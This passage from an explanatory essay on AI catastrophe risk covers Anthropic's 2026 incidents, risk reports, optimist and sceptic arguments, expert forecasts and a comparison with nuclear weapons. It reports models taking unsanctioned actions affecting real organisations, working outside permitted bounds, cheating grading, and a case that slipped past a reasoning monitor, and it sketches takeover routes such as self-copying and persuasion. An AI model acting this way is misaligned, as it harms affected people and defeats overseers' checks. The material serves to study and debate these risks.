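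These faults fit the definition of misalignment because the models used methods nobody intended, but they fall far short of a rebellion. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but few of those runs offered the same opportunity, so the search is a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute with internet access on and safeguards off, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

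### How safe the company and its reviewers think the models are

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Anthropic bases this rating on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about has low expected harm and that safeguards would probably prevent that misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong in several ways. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, in which case good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of safety.

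The August 2026 risk rating was "low", up from "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had described the risk from the previous year's models as "very low, but not fully negligible".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess of the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made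 them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers' reasoning matters more than the rating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the models' limited abilities. If models are safe chiefly because they can't yet do enough damage, they become less safe as the first premise comes true.

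### The technical optimists' case

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, made the technical optimists' case in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They point out that developers have far more power over an AI than parents have over a child or an employer has over a worker. A developer can read and change every number in the model, run it thousands of times in invented situations, and retrain it whenever it misbehaves. Nobody can do any of that to a human brain, yet most people grow up with tolerable values.

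Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model could secretly plot during training. Training adjusts every part of a network to improve performance on the task. Any parts used for plotting would not help with the task, so training would tend to repurpose them. Belrose and Pope also expect models to learn human moral judgements early, before becoming capable of anything dangerous, because these judgements appear throughout the training text.

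LeCun also argues that people want to dominate one another because evolution shaped them as social animals, and that intelligence does not itself produce that desire. Engineers, he says, can give a machine goals and build in limits that it can't override. He compares this work to the development of jet engines. Nobody could have worked out how to make them safe before they existed, and they became reliable through years of building, testing and repair.

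The 2026 incidents provide some support for the optimists' prediction that engineers will find faults and make them rarer. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, while its successor Mythos 5.1 and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The company also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning.

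Other parts of the same investigation count against them. Anthropic had full access to the model, but its tests before release did not detect misalignment this severe. Afterwards it could not find a single root cause in the training. Researchers who examined the activity inside the network found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. A developer may be able to read every number in a model without knowing what they mean. 30 per cent is also a high rate for a serious fault, even if the artificial setting makes the figure hard to interpret.

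### Gaps in the theory

The theory behind the fear of misaligned AI is older than these incidents. Whatever an agent's goals are, it is usually more likely to achieve them if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents changes to those goals. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. If it holds for AI, a system with a harmless-looking goal could still resist shutdown and compete with people for resources.

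In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the basic case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals will probably take control of the future. She accepted that this reasoning was worth taking seriously and listed the holes in it.

Her first doubt is about what it means to pursue a goal. The thesis fits an ideal agent that always does whatever best serves its aim. Such an agent would have a reason to control everything, because almost any resource might help a little. No physical system is like that, and many useful ones are very different from it. An AI could make a shop profitable by doing what good managers do, without ever considering whether to take over the world. Buyers might even prefer such an AI, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to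 staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace also asks how far an AI's values can stray before they become dangerous. People's values differ, and nobody regards each difference as a catastrophe. The argument therefore has to show that the error in an AI's values will be larger than people can live with, not just that alignment will be imperfect. Nobody knows how large an error people can live with. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out one value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose out of a drawing of a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but image models trained on photographs almost never do.

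Finally, seizing power makes sense for an AI only if it has long-term goals. A chess player who cares only about winning the current game has no reason to spend time gathering resources.

Bengio's answer begins with a developer giving an AI a main goal and a list of things it must not do, both in ordinary language. Problems arise when the goal is hard to reach within the rules, because the system then searches for a reading of them that lets it succeed, much as lawyers look for loopholes in a tax law. A more capable system will find more loopholes. The argument requires only strong pressure to finish a difficult task, not an ideal agent or strange values.

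The Mythos 5 incident looks much like what he describes. In one of Anthropic's later tests, the exercise had no solution inside the permitted area, and the model often went outside it. Grace's scenario in which most demand is for AI that doesn't try to bring about outcomes is also out of date, since companies now sell agents that work towards a goal for hours. But her other distinctions hold up well. In the incidents, Claude pursued a narrow task recklessly and showed no sign of pursuing any other goal. Becoming a system that seeks power for itself would take further steps, and the incidents provide no evidence for those.

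### Whether defences will hold

Some critics accept that AI will be powerful and sometimes misaligned, but trust people to handle it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two arguments of this kind from newspapers, interviews and essays.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed and weak regulation. Reducing those failings would reduce the threat, and society has good reasons to reduce them anyway. On this view, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

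Swoboda and colleagues agree that much of the danger comes from ordinary failings, but they reject the last step, because finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a disaster would happen. They also question whether human failings lie behind every case. Several research groups might each act sensibly, and others could still combine their results into something dangerous. A defender of the argument could call that lack of coordination a failing too, but then every harm from any technology would count as human frailty, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do.

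The Claude incidents fit both views. Anthropic believes they would not have happened without someone's configuration error, but it also says that a model should behave properly when other defences fail. That seems the safer standard, since people will keep making configuration errors.

A more hopeful argument is that people could stop a superintelligence at each of several points before it destroyed humanity. They would first have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the answer to an all-powerful malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one." Richards and colleagues added that an AI that depends on people for electricity and chips would have a reason to keep them alive.

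Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would offer almost no protection. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons facilities and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. This follows almost directly from their definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. Their reply is therefore much weaker for systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others, which will presumably come first.

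They see more promise in deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all. But people would need to recognise the danger in time and then agree to stop. Abilities sometimes appear in new models without warning, and developers understand little of how their models work. Competition gives each company a reason to play down the risk. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined it.

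Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out. (He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.) The recent record of noticing problems with AI is mixed. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company also overlooked an eleven-month gap in the filters that screen for chemical and biological misuse. People would notice an attack that killed people much sooner, but both of these were failures of defences that are supposed to work before anybody dies.

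Anthropic also checked whether its newer defences would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. A monitor that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning, which described the systems as simulated.

The third premise requires only one failure with severe enough results, not the failure of defences everywhere, so it is easier to support than it first appears. Small failures, however many, don't establish it, because a catastrophe needs a failure where the harm can grow faster than people can contain it.

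### From catastrophe to extinction

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at roughly a tenth of the world's population. Its historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed between 50 and 100 million people. Disasters of this scale have happened without technology, so the fourth premise requires only that AI could make another one more likely. The clearest way is an engineered disease, which would spread by itself and which nobody could recall. Most cyberattacks are easier to reverse because people can restore their systems, although a long failure of electricity or water could kill many.

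Extinction is a much stronger claim. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the results look right, and nobody writes the goals in.
2. A system may therefore end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
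3. A superintelligence with strange goals would want resources and would not want people to interfere.
4. It would win any conflict. People would die, largely as a side effect of whatever it was doing.
5. There is no second attempt. Engineers can practise on weak systems, but their methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The optimists and Grace dispute the second step, and the checkpoints argument is relevant to the fourth and fifth steps.

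Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, disputes the fourth step on different grounds. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being. He writes that he has never seen anyone who warns of extinction address this question with sophistication. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He also thinks that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about how wars work.

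Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection with a comparison to chess. A beginner playing the best computer program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Likewise, they argue, people can't say how a superintelligence would kill them but can predict that it would. The comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would win, but not that everyone would die. A chess program needs only to trap one king, while extinction means killing people on remote islands, in submarines and in mountain villages, including many who pose no threat to anyone. An AI could take control of the world without doing that. To predict extinction, one must add that the AI would use up something all people need, such as breathable air or a tolerable climate. Yudkowsky and Soares do add this, and much of their case for extinction depends on it.

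In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, tried to fill in the missing step. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate to test the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

The researchers judged nuclear war the least likely of the three to kill everyone, since people are too numerous and too widely spread for existing arsenals. They found disease more plausible but thought it would probably leave survivors. Even if it killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, 800,000 people would remain, and an AI trying to cause extinction would have to find them. The researchers also thought that someone could in principle make the planet too hot for people to survive by manufacturing enough of certain very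 powerful greenhouse gases. They could not rule out extinction by disease or climate change, but thought either would be immensely difficult to bring about and unlikely to happen by accident.

RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. The last is a serious obstacle today, because data centres rely on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. Yoshua Bengio sees advances in robotics as the development to watch, because an AI that could control robots to do physical work would no longer need people and would then have a reason to get rid of anyone who might turn it off.

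He doesn't expect such a system to bargain with people either. Countries and companies make deals because neither side can be sure of defeating the other, but a superintelligence might be sure of winning. Given those stakes, he says, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about, but most of the reassurances he hears are intuitions.

The demand for strong evidence is reasonable for misuse and reckless AI agents, where there are experiments and incidents to argue about, but it is harder to apply to extinction. Nobody can prove that an imagined superintelligence would be harmless, so if every unrefuted scenario counted as a serious danger, people could never stop worrying. The RAND study's four conditions are easier to work with because people can check whether each one holds. Anthropic found no sign of the first in the incidents of 2026, and no AI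 yet meets the last.

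## How likely experts and forecasters think a catastrophe is

Several researchers have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a few have rated AI, nuclear war and engineered disease on the same scale. The best-known early attempt is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe by about 2120. Rose Hadshar lists his figures in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

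| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% |
| All dangers, including some not listed here | 16.67% |

Ord's estimates make AI a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause a disaster from which humanity would never recover. A nuclear war that killed billions would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation. The estimates are one person's judgement, from two years before ChatGPT.

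### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute gathered estimates from 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Eighty participants were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests to predict events over a year or two, mostly in politics and economics.

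Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Then they joined teams, argued, and revised their forecasts if they wished. The institute offered prizes for good reasoning and for accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize. For distant dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the best predictions got the highest scores.

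A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians below are for the period up to 2100. They come from Hadshar, from the Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk, and from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
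|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but thought AI was five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests, roughly, that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. Many forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live in places nobody would target.

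The expert columns are harder to compare, because a different group produced each row. About 30 AI specialists judged AI, 13 nuclear specialists judged nuclear weapons, and only seven biology specialists answered the final survey on pathogens. We can't tell from their figures whether any one expert considers AI worse than nuclear war. People may also choose to study a danger because they already fear it.

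About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted these figures from the full report. One also noted that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were more open to unorthodox ideas.

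Reciprocal scoring seemed to support the lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The median estimate was 0.088 per cent among the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores, and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. But the superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so their better scores may have little to do with foresight.

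When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 to reduce existential risk, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the final survey, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. They seem to have thought that work on AI risk was underfunded compared with work on nuclear risk, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely.

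### Why the two groups did not converge

According to Karger and colleagues, four months of discussion barely moved either side. The gap between them, in percentage points, was widest for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, which it reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

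The researchers found little sign that either side had failed to listen to the other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The researchers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether the evaluators at METR (then called ARC Evals) would find that AI systems could operate independently and avoid deactivation. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

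The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. This question covered both a longer period and a wider range of harms, so the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the agreement.

The two groups still differed in their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly too once AI was far more capable than they were. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

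The project recruited its worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, its funder, and through the effective altruism community, so they do not represent AI experts in general. Participants who gave very different probabilities did not always disagree about policy. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying than to a 1 per cent chance.

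In a survey after the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so part of the original disagreement was about when AGI would arrive, but most of it was about what would happen afterwards.

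### How the near-term forecasts have scored

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. That July, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the AI experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

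Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, so the experts' better record on AI progress is weak evidence for their 3 per cent estimate.

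It is better evidence that the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is out of date. Their answers rose more than fourfold when they assumed that AGI would come by 2070, and they had thought rapid progress unlikely. For example, they gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9 per cent. A superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner should, by their own reasoning, give a higher figure.

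A later panel on biology made a similar mistake. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

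The panel expected AI to reach such abilities around 2030. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists on that test. If the experts stood by their earlier answers, their estimate of the risk had become five times as high within months. The real risk may not have risen as much, because a written test does not measure manual skill, and the novices in the laboratory trial described earlier gained no clear advantage from AI.

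### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than tournaments, but each person spends far less time on the question. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), led by the same Katja Grace who listed holes in the case for catastrophe. In October 2023 her team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that worried researchers would not be especially likely to reply, and checks found no large bias.

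The survey had three versions of the question about extinction, and no participant saw more than one of them.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
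| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Spelling out a mechanism may make an outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. The 100-year limit made no difference to the median.

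The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68 per cent thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad results at least a 5 per cent chance.

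Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though the two questions are nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the tournament's researchers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Those who saw the odds of some unlikely events as examples gave answers nearly a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. A reader replied that the effect could be much weaker in those groups and still lower their estimates a thousandfold.

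The results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the first one in the table. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median. People who attend a talk on extinction are not a random sample. The Harvard survey also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and took place more than two years later, after much AI progress.

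AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress can shift quickly. In the 2022 edition of Grace and colleagues' survey, they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 edition, they put that date at 2047, 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined why these views differ so much. ("P(doom)" is the common nickname for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities.

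Answers clustered around two views of AI. Respondents who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. Others saw future AI as an agent and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a person can think the risks are exaggerated and still want someone to work on them.

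Field found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis about why an AI might resist shutdown, or had only heard of it. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. He suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is limited. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Worry could also be the cause of the familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field's own experiment is evidence against his explanation. He gave participants one of four short passages, three of which warned about advanced technology, and found no clear effect on their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the 11 sceptics in the institute's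 project spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their views either.

### What prominent researchers say

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from zero for Yann LeCun, to about 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Grey and Segerie note that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, so two people who give the same figure may be predicting different things.

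Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Forbes Australia* reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

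Both men know the technology well, and researchers can test the mechanism Christiano described. But neither gave a number, and "high" could mean 10 per cent to one listener and 60 to another. Christiano's warning can at least be checked against events, because it has a three-year limit. If he meant 50 per cent and a sceptic would say nearly zero, three years without a takeover would halve the odds that he was right rather than the sceptic.

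### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar things have happened, as insurers do for car crashes, or on a tested theory of how the event would come about, as astronomers do for asteroids. Nobody has either for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A track record can give people reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, but a few dozen correct forecasts about elections reveal little about how well someone can forecast events that may have a one in a thousand chance.

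The probability of nuclear war is hard to estimate even with decades of experience. Many forecasters in the tournament started from the fact that no nuclear catastrophe, as the organisers defined it, had ever happened. Some then applied the rule of three, a statistical shortcut by which an event that hasn't occurred in n years is unlikely to have a yearly probability above 3/n. For 77 years that upper limit is about 3.9 per cent a year, a rate that would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95 per cent likely, so the record rules out very little. One team found that the answer changed tenfold or more depending on how the base rate was chosen.

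Models have not settled the matter for AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the path to catastrophe into steps, and Hadshar lists his probabilities for the first four by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically at a high level: 65 per cent.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
3. Making them safe is much harder than making them merely attractive to use: 40 per cent.
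4. Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth: 65 per cent.

Multiplying these figures gives about 14 per cent, and further steps bring Carlsmith's estimate of an existential catastrophe down to 5 per cent. Breaking the estimate into steps lets critics identify which one they think is wrong, but every input is still a judgement. Hadshar also lists Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 per cent by 2120, one ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's.

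Those who defend the estimates reply that declining to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because any decision implies something about the probability. Suppose a rule would cut the yearly chance of an AI disaster killing 800 million people by a tenth, but would cause 1,000 deaths a year by delaying useful products. The rule would save lives on balance if the yearly chance is above 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects it because of those deaths is acting as though the chance were lower.

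That is right, but the decision shows only whether the government puts the risk above or below 1 in 80,000 a year. It gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 3 per cent to one of 0.38 per cent. Here both estimates would lead to the same decision, because each comes to more than 1 in 80,000 a year when spread evenly to 2100. Fodor's figure would reverse the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the rule's effect on the risk is also a guess. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

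The figures are more useful for ranking dangers than for judging how large each one is. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that each answer partly reflects the person's general pessimism, or a habit of using large or small numbers. Such a habit distorts the size of a person's estimates much more than how that person ranks the dangers. Even if the superforecasters overstated every risk tenfold, they would still have put AI first for extinction and nuclear weapons first for the death of a tenth of humanity. That ranking records what one group feared most in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and nobody has measured the risks themselves.

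## The comparison with nuclear weapons and nuclear power

AI could do harm through misuse, as a nuclear bomb does when it works as its makers intended, or through misalignment, as a nuclear power plant does when it fails. It therefore helps to compare AI with weapons and with power plants separately.

### Seven features

| Feature | AI's danger compared with weapons | Governing AI compared with weapons | AI's danger compared with power plants | Governing AI compared with power plants |
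|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Lower today, disputed for the future | Harder, because people disagree about the danger | Potentially much higher | Harder, because nobody knows the worst accident |
| Need for scarce material | Higher, because a finished model needs few chips | Similar during training, harder afterwards | Little difference | Similar during training, harder afterwards |
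| Ease of detection | Higher | Harder | Higher | Harder |
| Number of actors | Higher | Harder, though companies must obey national law | Higher, because of the many users | Easier for developers, harder for users |
| Civilian use | Higher, because one model serves both purposes | Harder | Higher | Harder, because AI has so many uses |
| Ease of copying | Higher | Harder | Higher | Harder |
| Intent or accident | Higher, because accidents matter more | Harder, because threats do not deter accidents | Higher, because misuse matters more | Harder, because engineers cannot calculate intent |

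Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people today. Taipei Times (2022) reports that in most of the scenarios described by the climatologist Alan Robock, smoke from burning cities blots out the sun, crops fail and people starve across much of the world. Afina and Lewis write that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human life, but RAND researchers doubted that existing arsenals could kill everyone. No AI system has shown destructive power on either scale. The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima and Nagasaki also makes it harder to agree on rules for AI, since governments built the nuclear controls after those bombings.

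Engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor holds, so they can put an upper limit on what it could release, whereas nobody can put a similar limit on the harm AI could cause.

Inspectors can detect traces of enriched uranium, and nobody can hide a commercial power plant. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can pick up. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that inspectors can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by electricity use alone. Software that also tracks network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work.

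Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 2023 alone, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. More developers means more chances that one of them will be careless. But a government can fine or close a company on its own territory, which it can't do to a nuclear-armed rival. In this respect, AI developers are more like the companies that run nuclear power plants.

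Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because civilian nuclear power can be separated from weapons production. A country can generate nuclear electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so a treaty can allow one and forbid the other. AI has no equivalent dividing line, and restrictions on a general-purpose model also affect all its harmless uses.

The two dangers also overlap. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could help to start a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading them with information during a crisis. If AI raised the yearly chance of a war that would kill a billion people from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000 (invented figures), it would add 100,000 expected deaths a year. Those deaths would be part of AI's marginal risk even though nuclear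 weapons caused them, so a ranking that treats the two dangers as separate leaves out AI's contribution to nuclear risk.

Destructive power matters more than any other row of the table, because something that is easy to copy and hard to detect is a great danger only if it can also do great harm. AI comes out worse on almost every row except this one, so counting rows is misleading. The evidence about AI is also weakest on destructive power.

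### Whether the analogy helps

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence", then followed up the reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out those that made no recommendations about AI or did not engage enough with nuclear history or theory.

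She sorted the works by the problem they address:

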